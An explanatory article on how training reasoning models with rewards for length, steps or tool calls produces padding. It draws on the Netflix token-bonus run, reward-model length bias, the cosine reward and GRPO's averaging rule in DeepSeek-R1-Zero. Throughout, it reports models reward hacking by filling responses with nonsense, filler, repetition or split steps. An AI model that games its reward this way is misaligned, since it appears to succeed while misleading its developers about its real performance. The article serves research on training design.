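# Rewarding effort and resource use instead of outcomes when training reasoning models

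## What it means to reward effort rather than results

Reasoning models are language models that write out their working before they answer. Developers train them with rewards. The model attempts a question, a program or a second model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Developers usually want the score to depend on whether the answer is right, but sometimes part of it depends on how much the model wrote, how many steps it took or how often it called an outside program. Whether developers intended this or discovered it afterwards, the model is being rewarded for effort, and training tends to produce more of whichever kind of effort is easiest.

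In a Netflix project described in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to judge whether a user's query broke the company's sensitivity guidelines. When they rewarded it only for agreeing with human annotators, its written reasoning shrank from about 300 tokens to about 170, and its judgements got worse. (A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word.) To counter this, they added a bonus that grew with every token. The reasoning stopped shrinking, but the model wrote repetitive nonsense until it hit the maximum of 8,192 tokens, roughly 6,000 words, and its score fell to about a quarter of what it had been before training.

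They then tried two fixes. One reduced the reward for each token a response fell short of a target length, and the model wrote fluent filler before guessing. The other gave the length bonus only for correct answers, and only below 1,000 tokens.

| What the reward paid for | Score (macro-F1) | Typical length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 0.805 | 300 |
| Right answers only | 0.749 | 170 |
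| Right answers, plus a bonus for every token | 0.210 | 8,192 |
| Right answers, less a charge for missing a target length | 0.760 | 990 |
| Right answers, with a capped length bonus for right answers only | 0.851 | 980 |

Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives the "yes" and "no" cases equal weight. The last two runs ended at almost the same length, but their scores differed by nine points, so length alone can't explain the better score.

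The per-token bonus is an input-based signal, meaning a training signal or measure that depends on the resources used (tokens, steps, tool calls, money) and not on the result. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final result is right. Padding is tokens, steps or calls that raise the measured input without improving the result. The Netflix model's nonsense was padding. It was also reward hacking, which means scoring well on the reward as written without doing what the reward's designers wanted.

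### How reward changes a model

A reasoning model's chain of thought is the text it writes while working towards its answer. Developers train the model with reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. In each round, the model writes several responses to the same question, and a checker scores each one, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program then subtracts the group's average score from each response's score to get that response's advantage. It updates the model to make responses with positive advantage more likely and those with negative advantage less likely.

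Suppose the model writes eight responses (the number Dong and colleagues used) and three are right. The average reward is 0.375, so each right response has an advantage of +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. The same advantage applies to the entire response, so training makes every step in a right response more likely, whether or not that step helped.

Now suppose all eight responses are wrong. Every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the question. If a bonus of 0.0001 per token is then added, seven responses of 1,000 tokens score 0.1 each and one of 3,000 tokens scores 0.3, which gives the long one an advantage of +0.175. The update makes the long response more likely even though it is also wrong. The same thing happens when all eight are right. An input-based signal therefore has the most influence when outcomes tie, on questions the model always fails or has already mastered.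 A tiny bonus is not much of a safeguard, since many training programs divide the advantages by their spread, which scales up small differences.

### The reward as an equation

Let L be the number of tokens in a response and p(L) the chance that a response of that length is right. Let b be a bonus per token and c a price per token. The expected reward is then

R = p(L) + bL − cL.

If accuracy at a length of L tokens is p(L) = 0.9(1 − exp(−L/1000)), it starts at zero, climbs quickly and levels off at 90%. An extra token at length L raises accuracy by about 0.0009 × exp(−L/1000).

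With no bonus and a penalty of 0.00003 per token, the best length is where one more token raises accuracy by exactly as much as it adds to the penalty. That requires exp(−L/1000) = 1/30, so L = 1000 × ln 30, or about 3,400 tokens. At that length, the model is right 87% of the time and the total penalty is about 0.10. Reaching 89% would take another 1,100 tokens, which would add more to the penalty than to accuracy.

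When b and c are both zero, the reward has no penalty for extra tokens. Going from 10,000 tokens to 20,000 raises the chance of a right answer by only about 0.00004, which is negligible in practice, but the reward still favors the longer response.

When the per-token bonus b is larger than the per-token penalty c, every extra token adds to the reward, whatever it contains. If the penalty stays at 0.00003 and the bonus is 0.00005, a response of 3,400 tokens earns about 0.94 and one of 8,192 tokens earns about 1.06. Three quarters of that increase is the bonus net of the penalty. The reward is therefore highest at whatever length limit the developer set.

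A per-token bonus smaller than the per-token penalty only reduces the net penalty. With a bonus of 0.00002, the best length rises from 3,400 to 4,500 tokens. A penalty above 0.0009 is too large, because the penalty for even the first token then exceeds the reward it adds, and the best response is empty.

The curve's shape comes from *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), which found that accuracy on basic arithmetic followed this kind of exponential, with a scale of about 1,000 tokens, plus a term for errors that pile up in long responses. The 0.9 is only illustrative. The error term matters, because in the same tests a standard model, Phi-4, averaged 379 tokens and 79% accuracy, while its reasoning-trained version averaged 6,066 tokens and 72%. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) also measured gains that shrank with length and turned negative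 past about 12,000 tokens. Accuracy peaked near 1,500 tokens on easy problems and kept improving up to about 8,000 on hard ones, so no single length suits every question.

The curve is also too optimistic at short lengths. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Think More or Read More?*, capped models at different lengths and found S-shaped curves, with accuracy near zero below the length a solution needs, then a steep rise, then a plateau. If all of a model's attempts fall short of the needed length, extra tokens add almost no accuracy, so a penalty on tokens gives the shortest failure the best score and training pushes the model away from the solution. A modest bonus for using more tokens could help in that case, which is one reasonable argument for including one.

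The equation's biggest simplification is that p depends only on length. A model in training can change what it writes as well as how much, and in the Netflix case the added tokens were harmful. At 0.0002 a token, the rate in the successful final scheme, an uncapped bonus would add 1.64 for a full 8,192-token response, compared with 1 for a right answer. A model could then abandon accuracy and still earn a higher reward. Giving the bonus only for right answers prevents this, because nonsense that ruins the answer also loses the bonus. This restriction doesn't stop a model from padding a correct answer, but the 1,000-token cap does, which is presumably why responses settled just below that length.

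### How inputs come to earn reward

The most direct way to reward effort is an explicit bonus. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested a reward very close to the equation above. It gave 1 for a right answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus the response's length as a fraction of the maximum. A variant added a bonus for each use of words such as "wait" and "verify", up to twenty. A penalty can also reward length. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) penalized wrong answers less the longer they were, so when a model was likely to fail, a longer response earned a better score. Extra text can waste compute even when it isn't gibberish. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), a reward for long reasoning lengthened it, but the later growth tended to come with more circular steps.

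Training can also reward length when a second model scores the answers. Developers often use such a model, called a reward model and trained to imitate human preferences, when no program can check an answer. Length isn't an explicit criterion, but *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) cites work by Singhal and colleagues that found a strong correlation between reward-model scores and text length. Written rubrics don't necessarily solve the problem. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) scored a model's reasoning against rubrics, and when the experimenters removed the length penalty, responses grew without bound and without matching gains in correctness.

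Other flaws lie in the training formula, and these are harder to spot because the reward itself may be sound. Training assigns one advantage to the whole response but updates the model token by token, so developers have to choose how to average over tokens. With one response of 100 tokens and another of 1,000, averaging over all the tokens together gives the long response ten elevenths of the weight. Averaging within each response first gives the two responses equal weight, but each token in the long one then counts a tenth as much as a token in the short one. The two methods differ by one line of code. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, describes two otherwise identical runs in which that line made one model concise and the other rambling.

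Practitioners disagree about which average is safer. *Learning When to Think* (2026) pools the tokens because, when averaging within each response, the model learns too little from long responses, which handle the hardest problems. *Ring-Zero* (2026), an account of training a trillion-parameter model, reports that pooling gave long responses extra credit, so answers to simple questions that the model already got right at the first attempt kept getting longer. Both can be right, because pooling strengthens whatever the model learns from long responses, good or bad, while averaging within each response penalizes long wrong answers too lightly (the fault in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, discussed in its own section below).

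Finally, a developer may reward each reasoning step or each tool call (a request to an outside program such as a search engine). If every acceptable step earns a point, a model can double its score by splitting each step in two. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, reports several studies in which models trained on mathematics added many correct but unnecessary steps, or in some cases cut their steps to almost none, without answering more questions correctly.

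A reward that ignores length is a different problem from one that includes a bonus for length, although the symptoms can look alike. *Efficient Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek R1 wrote 619 tokens when asked for 1 plus 2, where 17 would have been enough. This is an example of overthinking, which means continuing to reason after reaching the answer, or for so long that accuracy falls. Removing a length bonus is the obvious first step when there is one, but overthinking can also occur without it. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) proved that no finite expected stopping time is optimal when the reward depends only on the outcome, which is the general form of the b = c = 0 case. They conclude that any fix must make the reward depend on length, for instance through a length penalty, a term that falls as the response grows.

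The theorem describes the best possible policy, but training does not necessarily move towards it. When the Netflix model was rewarded only for right answers, with no penalty for using tokens, its reasoning got shorter because quick guesses scored at least as well as long deliberation. In the audio experiments, outcome-only training reduced length almost to zero. Without a token penalty, length drifts towards whatever length is associated with success among the responses the model samples.

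### Why a designer might pay for effort anyway

One reason to reward effort is to counter the drift towards brevity. Dong and colleagues added their bonus because an outcome reward was destroying the reasoning they hoped to improve. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* gives a more optimistic reason, that longer responses often go with a wider search for solutions and so might be better.

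The broader reason for rewarding effort is that outcomes can be rare, late or hard to check. A model that fails a question eight times out of eight gets no guidance from an outcome reward. A model that works for thousands of tokens gets its only score at the end. Human annotators may also disagree about the right answer to some questions, such as whether a query is insensitive. Effort has none of these drawbacks, because every response has a length that a computer can count immediately with almost no computation.

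Models can sometimes learn well from a reward that doesn't check whether their answers are correct. Because checked answers in mathematics are expensive and scarce, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models without them, using a reward based only on a response's format and length. Across six models, this gave between 92% and 107% of the average accuracy achieved by training on correct answers. The model at the top of that range averaged 56.8 with the format and length reward and 53.0 with correct answers, although more than half of that lead came from two extra questions on a thirty-question exam. Rewarding format alone raised the same model's average from 36.6 to 51.6, so most of the improvement had little to do with length.

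In that experiment, the length reward rose only until a response filled half the available space, then fell. When Xin and colleagues moved the peak to the very end, responses soon reached the limit. Xin and colleagues also say that the models had to know the mathematics already. They expect limited gains from a weak base model, since rewarding format and length can bring out an existing ability but provides no information about which answer is correct.

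The length of a chain of thought is an unreliable measure even of how hard a model is working. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes one study in which length often reflected how closely a problem resembled the training data more than how much computation it needed. It cites another in which models wrote more as problems got harder, but then began to write less while they still had plenty of their token allowance left.

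## Two experiments in which length itself earned reward

Before reasoning models existed, chat models trained on human preferences gave longer answers as training went on. Most researchers dismissed this as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tested whether the longer answers accounted for most of the improvement from training. As part of the test, they trained chat models with a reward based only on token count.

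### How a reward model comes to prefer long answers

The method they studied, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has two stages. A developer first collects pairs of answers to the same question, with a label for the better one, and trains a reward model to give each answer a score r. Training adjusts the scores until the formula

P(answer 1 is the better one) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

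fits the labels as well as it can. The developer then trains the chat model on the reward model's scores. A further term, the KL penalty, lowers the reward as the chat model's writing drifts away from that of the model it started as.

Singhal and colleagues used 7-billion-parameter Llama models and three datasets. WebGPT has open-ended questions with pairs of answers that people compared. Stack has technical questions from Stack Exchange, and the answer with more upvotes counts as better. RLCD has conversations in which a language model wrote both answers, one of them from a prompt designed to make it worse.

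| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer has the better label | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between its scores and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Chat model's average tokens, before and after training | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that remains at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

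The labels favour longer answers only slightly. A reward model that based its scores only on which answer was longer would best fit the RLCD labels by scoring the longer answer ln(0.631/0.369), or about 0.54, higher. On WebGPT the gap would be 0.23. Yet the real reward models' scores followed length closely, and most closely on WebGPT, where the labels favoured length least.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues recorded the reward model's confidence in each training pair over several passes through the data. For most pairs, the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the reward model had learned almost nothing from them. In most of the pairs it scored confidently, the preferred answer was the longer one. When it was confidently wrong, it had nearly always scored the longer answer higher. Length is easier to learn than quality from noisy comparisons, so it influenced the scores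 far more than it had influenced the labels.

Balancing the data, the natural fix, had mixed results. Removing pairs until long and short answers won equally often eliminated the WebGPT reward model's correlation with length, but also reduced its accuracy to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected by chance. On RLCD, the correlation barely changed. On Stack, a chat model trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of only 148 tokens, shorter than before training, and AI judges preferred them to answers from standard training 57% of the time. Another fix added pairs that compared a poor answer to the question with a good answer to a different question. This halved the WebGPT correlation with length without reducing accuracy.

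The direction of the bias also depends on what people were judging. The same group's reward model for harmlessness tended to give shorter answers higher scores, perhaps because refusals are both short and harmless.

### Training on length alone

The last row of the table comes from sorting answers by length into 20-token bins and comparing scores before and after training within each bin. By this measure, longer answers accounted for about 98% of the reward gain on WebGPT, 73% on RLCD and 47% on Stack. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because the trained model's answers were so much longer that few bins contained answers from both models. In a run with a stronger KL penalty, the lengths were closer and the share was 85%. The Stack figure probably understates the effect of length, since the starting model's answers were already near the 256-token limit and had little room to grow.

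The experimenters also tried subtracting a length penalty from the reward. On WebGPT and Stack, the reward then did not rise during training, which suggests that training had trouble improving anything other than length.

For the run that rewarded only length, they replaced the reward model with

R = 1 − |length / L − 1|,

where L is a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. On WebGPT, an answer of 100 tokens earns 0.64, one of 156 earns 1 and one of 230 earns 0.53. The reward therefore has a peak, unlike the uncapped bonus in the Netflix project. A panel of simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, then compared each model's answers with those of the starting model. The table gives the share of comparisons each one won, with its average length in tokens.

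| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| Trained on length alone | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Trained on length alone, no KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| No training, longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

The length formula came within two points of the learned reward model on every dataset. The AI judges may also favour long answers, which could explain the result on Stack, where picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won 57% of comparisons. A preference for length doesn't explain the results on the other two datasets, where answers picked this way were longer than the length-trained model's but won only about half the time.

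Training on length must therefore have changed something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetition, so the model had to reach the target length by writing more descriptive answers. This fits the results on WebGPT and RLCD, where runs without the penalty produced longer answers that won less often. If they are right, some of the longer answers were better, but a win rate of 58% still doesn't show that the reward model has learned anything about quality beyond what a token count captures. No people rated these answers, so it's unclear how much of the improvement a human reader would have noticed.

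### Length bias in newer reward models

Length bias has persisted, but it no longer always favours long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model chose between a wrong answer of about 184 words and a right answer of about 171 words, then between the same wrong answer and a wordier version of the right one, at about 477 words. A model without length bias would choose the right answer equally often in both cases. An older model, based on DeBERTa, chose the right answer about half the time when the lengths were similar, but usually chose it when it was wordy. Several newer and stronger models chose the right answer less often when it was wordy. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

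Fein and colleagues corrected much of this without retraining. They located the direction in a reward model's activations that separates wordy answers from concise ones, and removed it before the model computed its score. In the DeBERTa model, the correlation between score and length dropped from 0.61 to 0.07. Average accuracy on a standard benchmark across the five models fell from 70.1% to 69.3%.

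The effect on the trained model can still be large. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), training Qwen3-8B against a reward model doubled its average answer length on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. An alternative that rescaled the rewards raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with answers averaging 1,178 tokens. Its gains were at least comparable to the standard method's, so the extra thousand tokens had added very little to performance.

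Testing a reward model before training doesn't reliably catch length bias. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on a large reasoning model, describes checking its language-model graders for this bias before training, but the bias often appeared anyway once training began. The developers switched to monitoring during training and recalibrated the grader whenever the model started gaining reward from length.

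Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found one reason such checks mislead. They retested a published correction that had cut the overall correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. After the correction, when answers to the same question were compared, as they are in training, all four modern reward models scored short answers higher on chat prompts and long answers higher on mathematics.

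Removing the reward for length can also cause other problems. In the same work, a length penalty shortened a small Llama model's answers from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy didn't fall this way in runs without the penalty, so the reward model's ordinary influence wasn't the cause. Lamparth and colleagues' explanation is that a length penalty discourages hedging, and reward models already tend to score confident answers higher. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't change, so a developer who tested only that would have missed the decline.

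### The cosine reward

Yeo and colleagues wanted long responses because long chains of thought leave room to try several approaches, backtrack and correct mistakes. Models trained on them also did better. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a Llama model trained on long worked examples passed 70% accuracy, while one trained on short examples levelled off below 55%.

They had trouble controlling response length. They took a version of that model that had already learned from long examples and gave it a reward of 1 for each right answer. Even without a length bonus, its responses grew until they exceeded the available space, and accuracy collapsed. They therefore combined the smaller penalty for long wrong answers with a higher reward for short right ones to discourage unnecessary length.

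The reward follows a cosine curve. Let M be the limit of 14,336 tokens and let

s(L) = ½(1 + cos(πL/M)),

which falls smoothly from 1 for an empty response to 0 at the limit. With the values from the main experiments, the reward is

- 1 + s(L) for a right answer,
- −10 × s(L) for a wrong answer,
- −10 for any response that reaches the limit.

A wrong answer scores −9.88 at 1,000 tokens and −2.09 at 10,000, so the extra length raises its score by 7.8 points. A right answer's score falls only from 1.99 to 1.21 over the same range.

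These values reward length on far more questions than the description might suggest. If the model has a chance p of being right, its expected reward below the limit is

p(1 + s) − 10(1 − p)s = p + (11p − 10)s.

When p is below 10/11, or about 91%, the factor in front of s is negative. Because s falls as the response gets longer, the reward then rises with length, even if the extra text doesn't improve accuracy. On a question the model never solves, the highest-scoring response stops just short of the limit, where the penalty for a wrong answer is almost zero.

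The reward kept length and accuracy stable in the Llama model, where training with the plain reward had collapsed. Training with the plain reward also collapsed on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, while the cosine reward with a repetition penalty (described below) raised the average score on four tests from 47.3% to 49.7%.

The conference version of the paper, published under the lead author's Chinese name, adds a comparison on a larger model. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 without first showing it worked examples. After 80 training steps, its accuracy in percent was as follows:

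| Test | Plain reward | Cosine reward | Cosine reward and repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 16.9 | 20.4 | 20.6 |
| MATH-500 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 81.8 |
| TheoremQA (science and mathematics) | 36.6 | 38.0 | 39.1 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 47.1 | 47.1 | 45.5 |
| Average | 45.1 | 46.9 | 46.8 |

The cosine reward had a modest lead of 1.8 points on average, all of it from mathematics and science. It's hard to say which part of the reward produced the gain. Unlike the plain reward, it also penalizes wrong answers, gives less reward for longer right answers and imposes a heavy penalty for reaching the limit. None of the experiments tested the smaller penalty for long wrong answers on its own. The penalty for reaching the limit could explain much of the stability, since the plain runs failed by overrunning it.

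Yeo and colleagues tested a reward that rose from 0 to 10 as right answers got longer but was the same for wrong answers of any length. Response length grew explosively, and the model became worse at stopping in time. Responses were also longer when right answers earned 5 to 6 points than when they earned 9 to 10, although the length penalty was the same. They interpret this as learned risk aversion, in which a model needs to be surer of its answer before stopping when a right answer is worth less relative to a wrong one.

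A longer context didn't always improve results either. With the same number of training samples, models with a total context of about 8,000 tokens did better than models with 4,000 or 16,000. Yeo and colleagues think that models need more training before they can use the longer context.

### Repetition and the penalty for it

After enough training with the cosine reward, the Llama model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also wrote "alternatively," less often, which Yeo and colleagues took as a sign that it was trying fewer approaches. According to the equation above, repetition should appear on hard questions first, because the reward for useless length is greatest when p is close to zero. Across training runs, Yeo and colleagues likewise observed more repetition when the model's accuracy was low.

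Their fix was a penalty on repeated text. A program finds any 40-token sequence that has already appeared in the response and subtracts 0.05 for every token in the repeat. Under the cosine reward, one more token in a wrong answer adds at most 0.0011, so the penalty for a repeated token is about 45 times the most that token can add. Repeating a 200-token passage once subtracts 10 points, as much as the worst possible wrong answer does.

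The placement of the penalty within the response also mattered. A single deduction for the whole response would discourage the good reasoning along with the loop. Yeo and colleagues applied the penalty to the repeated tokens and reduced it by 1% for each token further back, so text 500 tokens before the loop receives less than 1% of the penalty at the loop's start. In a separate comparison, fading the penalty this way raised accuracy on MATH-500 from 55.7% to about 58%, though results on other tests were mixed.

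In the Llama model, the repetition penalty shortened responses and improved accuracy. In the 32-billion-parameter model it didn't change the average, possibly because repetition hadn't yet set in after 80 steps. The penalty applies only to exact repeats of 40 tokens or more, so a model can avoid it by rewording the same point each time, and the cosine reward still favours the extra length.

### Later rewards for length

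Other developers have since run into the same problem with simpler rewards. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* reports that models exploited its length bonus.

*Chart-RVR* (2025) trained models to answer questions about charts. Its length reward led some smaller models to pad their responses with blank lines or repeated text, usually early in training, which could cause a sudden collapse from which the model never recovered. The developers replaced this reward with a stepped bonus, paying half at 100 tokens and the full amount above a higher threshold, so that models lengthened their reasoning gradually. They also gave no reward to a response with more than five line breaks in a row. That check is even narrower than the 40-token rule, but the stepped bonus has the advantage of giving no extra reward for text beyond the upper threshold.

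A limit of this kind may be enough to prevent repetition in some cases. Xin and colleagues, whose length reward peaked at half the available space, tracked the longest repeated passage in each response. There was a good deal of repetition at the start, mostly from formatting errors such as writing the answer box several times, but it fell sharply within 15 training steps and stayed low. A run rewarded for correct answers showed the same early repetition, so the length reward probably didn't cause it.

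*Think Longer to Explore Deeper* (2026) also encourages length only after failure, but removes most of the incentive to continue indefinitely. Each question's target length is the length of the original model's response plus a fixed increment. A wrong answer loses reward in proportion to how far it falls short of the target. Wrong answers that reach the target and right answers of any length receive no length penalty. If the original response had 2,000 tokens and the increment is 1,000, lengthening a wrong answer from 2,500 tokens to 3,000 increases its reward, but lengthening it further to 10,000 does not. Unlike the cosine reward, this formula gives the model no reason to write up to the limit on a question it can't solve. The model could still reach the target with filler, as the Netflix model did when its reward penalized missing a target length.

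## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: how an averaging rule favoured long wrong answers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model whose responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, although its reward had no term for length. The model also became far better at mathematics, and DeepSeek concluded that it had learned to solve problems by thinking for longer. Two months later, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) argued in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that some of the growth in length might come from a division in the training formula.

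### What DeepSeek reported

Developers usually train a model on worked examples before they start reinforcement learning. In *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the developers skipped that step. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model that had only learned to continue text, and told it to write its reasoning before its answer. A program rewarded right answers to mathematics and coding problems, and another reward covered the format. They avoided reward models because they had found them susceptible to reward hacking in long training runs.

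On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the model's accuracy rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Taking the most common of 64 answers to each question raised it to 86.7%. A revised version of the paper gives 77.9% instead of 71.0% for single answers. Responses grew longer throughout training, which Guo and colleagues called "an intrinsic development within the model". The model also began to revisit its earlier steps, and in one response it stopped partway through to note "an aha moment".

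Liu and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V3-Base on 500 mathematics questions and found that it already wrote phrases associated with self-correction, such as "Aha" and "wait", before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected on its work more often, but this didn't reliably help. The researchers sampled 100 responses to each question that had prompted some reflection. On nearly half of these questions, responses with reflection were no more accurate than those without it.

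### The GRPO loss

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm it had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). GRPO follows the group-based training procedure described earlier. For one question, the program adjusts the model to increase

J = (1/G) Σᵢ (1/Lᵢ) Σₜ min[ρᵢₜAᵢ, clip(ρᵢₜ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ] − βD.

The loss is −J, so reducing the loss and increasing J are the same thing. The terms are

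- G, the number of responses in the group;
- Lᵢ, the number of tokens in response i;
- ρᵢₜ, the model's current probability of writing token t of response i, divided by the probability when it sampled the response;
- Aᵢ, the response's advantage, here also divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards;
- clip, which limits ρ to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, so that one update can't change the model too much;
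- D, the distance from a reference model, and β, the weight of this KL penalty.

With the usual ε of 0.2, the formula gives no further incentive to raise the probability of a token in a right answer once that probability has risen by a fifth, say from 1% to 1.2%. Every ρ equals 1 at the start of an update, so the update initially pushes each token's log-probability with a strength of Aᵢ/Lᵢ, ignoring the KL penalty and the constant 1/G.

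### Dividing by length

Suppose half of a group's answers are right and get a reward of 1, and half are wrong and get 0. The average and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so right answers have an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The push on each token is then as follows.

| | 100-token response | 1,000-token response |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | +0.01 | +0.001 |
| Wrong answer | −0.01 | −0.001 |

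Suppose the model reaches a point where it can write "Therefore" and finish at 100 tokens, or write "Wait" and finish at 1,000. If both responses are wrong, training discourages "Therefore" ten times as strongly as "Wait", so the model becomes more likely to carry on. It becomes more likely to stop if both are right, because training then encourages "Therefore" ten times as strongly. The extra 900 tokens don't affect the result in either case, so an unbiased rule would treat the two words alike.

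The net effect therefore depends on how often the model succeeds. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that high accuracy tends to shorten responses and low accuracy tends to lengthen them. The rule has no effect on questions the model always fails, because every advantage is zero, whereas the cosine reward favoured length most strongly on those questions.

R1-Zero's training probably used this division. *DeepSeek-R1* cites *DeepSeekMath* for its algorithm, whose formula includes it, and *Learning When to Think* calls averaging within each response the default DeepSeek formulation. Some doubt remains because the formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* omits the division. That formula uses a single probability ratio for the whole response and, taken literally, has no length bias of this kind.

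Liu and colleagues examined five open-source implementations of PPO, an older algorithm that other groups had used to reproduce R1-Zero's results. All five divided by response length, although PPO's formula doesn't call for it. Liu and colleagues suspect that programmers carried the habit over from pretraining, where the division is harmless because every block of text has the same length.

Dividing by length can help stabilise training. According to *VL Norm* (2025), the variance of a response's contribution to the update grows in proportion to its length, so without some correction, a few long responses can dominate an update.

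### Dividing by the spread of scores

Liu and colleagues found another bias in the advantage, which is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If one answer in eight is right, the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division roughly triples every advantage. If four in eight are right, the standard deviation is 0.5, and the division only doubles them. Questions that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves therefore have more influence than their rewards alone would give them.

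If a question's influence is measured by the total of its positive advantages, the division raises the influence of the question with one right answer from 44% to 66% of the evenly split question's. The distortion grows with the size of the group. When one answer in 64 is right, the division multiplies the advantages by eight. This changes which questions the model learns from, though it doesn't directly favour length.

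### The corrected loss

Liu and colleagues' correction, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), removes both divisions. It defines the advantage as the reward minus the group's average and replaces Lᵢ with a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens. If the constant is 3,000, each token of a wrong answer in the evenly split group gets a push of −0.5/3,000, whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000.

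They compared GRPO with Dr. GRPO by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on competition mathematics with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At first, responses got longer under both methods as the reward rose. When the reward began to level off, responses kept growing under GRPO but not under Dr. GRPO. On five mathematics tests, the model trained with Dr. GRPO gave much shorter wrong answers and was about as accurate as the one trained with GRPO.

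With the averaging rule corrected, responses still grew longer early in training, so the rule can't have been the only cause of that growth. The later growth mostly disappeared with no loss of accuracy, which suggests that it was padding.

Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model given extra training on mathematical text. Under GRPO, accuracy and response length rose together, which could easily be mistaken for the model learning to reason at length. Dr. GRPO removed much of the increase in length.

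With the same prompt format, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 16.7% on AIME 2024 before training and 43.3% after 27 hours of training with the corrected loss on eight GPUs. Responses in these tests were limited to 3,000 tokens, so a model can improve a great deal without very long reasoning. The result doesn't show how much the correction contributed, because there was no matching GRPO run.

### Pooling the tokens

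*DAPO* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed the same part of the formula for different reasons. The team, from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, was trying to reproduce DeepSeek's results on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Plain GRPO reached only 30% on AIME 2024, compared with the 47% DeepSeek had reported for the same base model.

They thought that averaging within each response caused two problems. The model learned too little from good long solutions, as described earlier. It was also too weakly discouraged from writing long responses of gibberish and repetition, so length and randomness rose in an unhealthy way. They replaced the two averages in GRPO with a single division by the total number of tokens in the group. If a group contained only the two wrong answers in the table above, with the same advantage of −1, every token in both would get a push of −1/1,100.

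The change had little effect on accuracy. Yu and colleagues added their improvements one at a time, and this one raised the AIME score from 41% to 42%. The reward already included a penalty for overlong responses, so this gain may understate the effect on a run without such a penalty. Replacing questions on which every answer was right or every answer was wrong, which provide no signal, then raised the score from 42% to 50%. Yu and colleagues kept the new average mainly because it made training more stable and response length grow more steadily.

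Yu and colleagues see longer responses as giving a model more room to explore, and they did not design DAPO to make responses short. They report that the model almost never checked its work or backtracked early in training but often did so later. After they removed the bias towards long wrong answers, responses still grew overall, though length stagnated or fell for long periods. This is further evidence that GRPO's averaging rule wasn't the only reason R1-Zero's responses grew longer.

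Pooling introduces a different imbalance. If a group has four right answers of 500 tokens each and four wrong ones of 1,500 each, the wrong answers have three quarters of the tokens and so three quarters of the weight. The update then mostly discourages wrong answers instead of reinforcing right ones. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither average is fully satisfactory, and that the better choice varies between models.

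*EviRover* (2026) argues against pooling for agents, whose responses vary greatly in length. If one response has 10,000 tokens and seven have 500, the long one gets 74% of the weight. By the usual formula, the effective sample size then falls from eight responses to fewer than two. Even so, *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that most training libraries have adopted pooling, so a new project is less likely to have the bias Liu and colleagues described.

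### A separate argument about PPO

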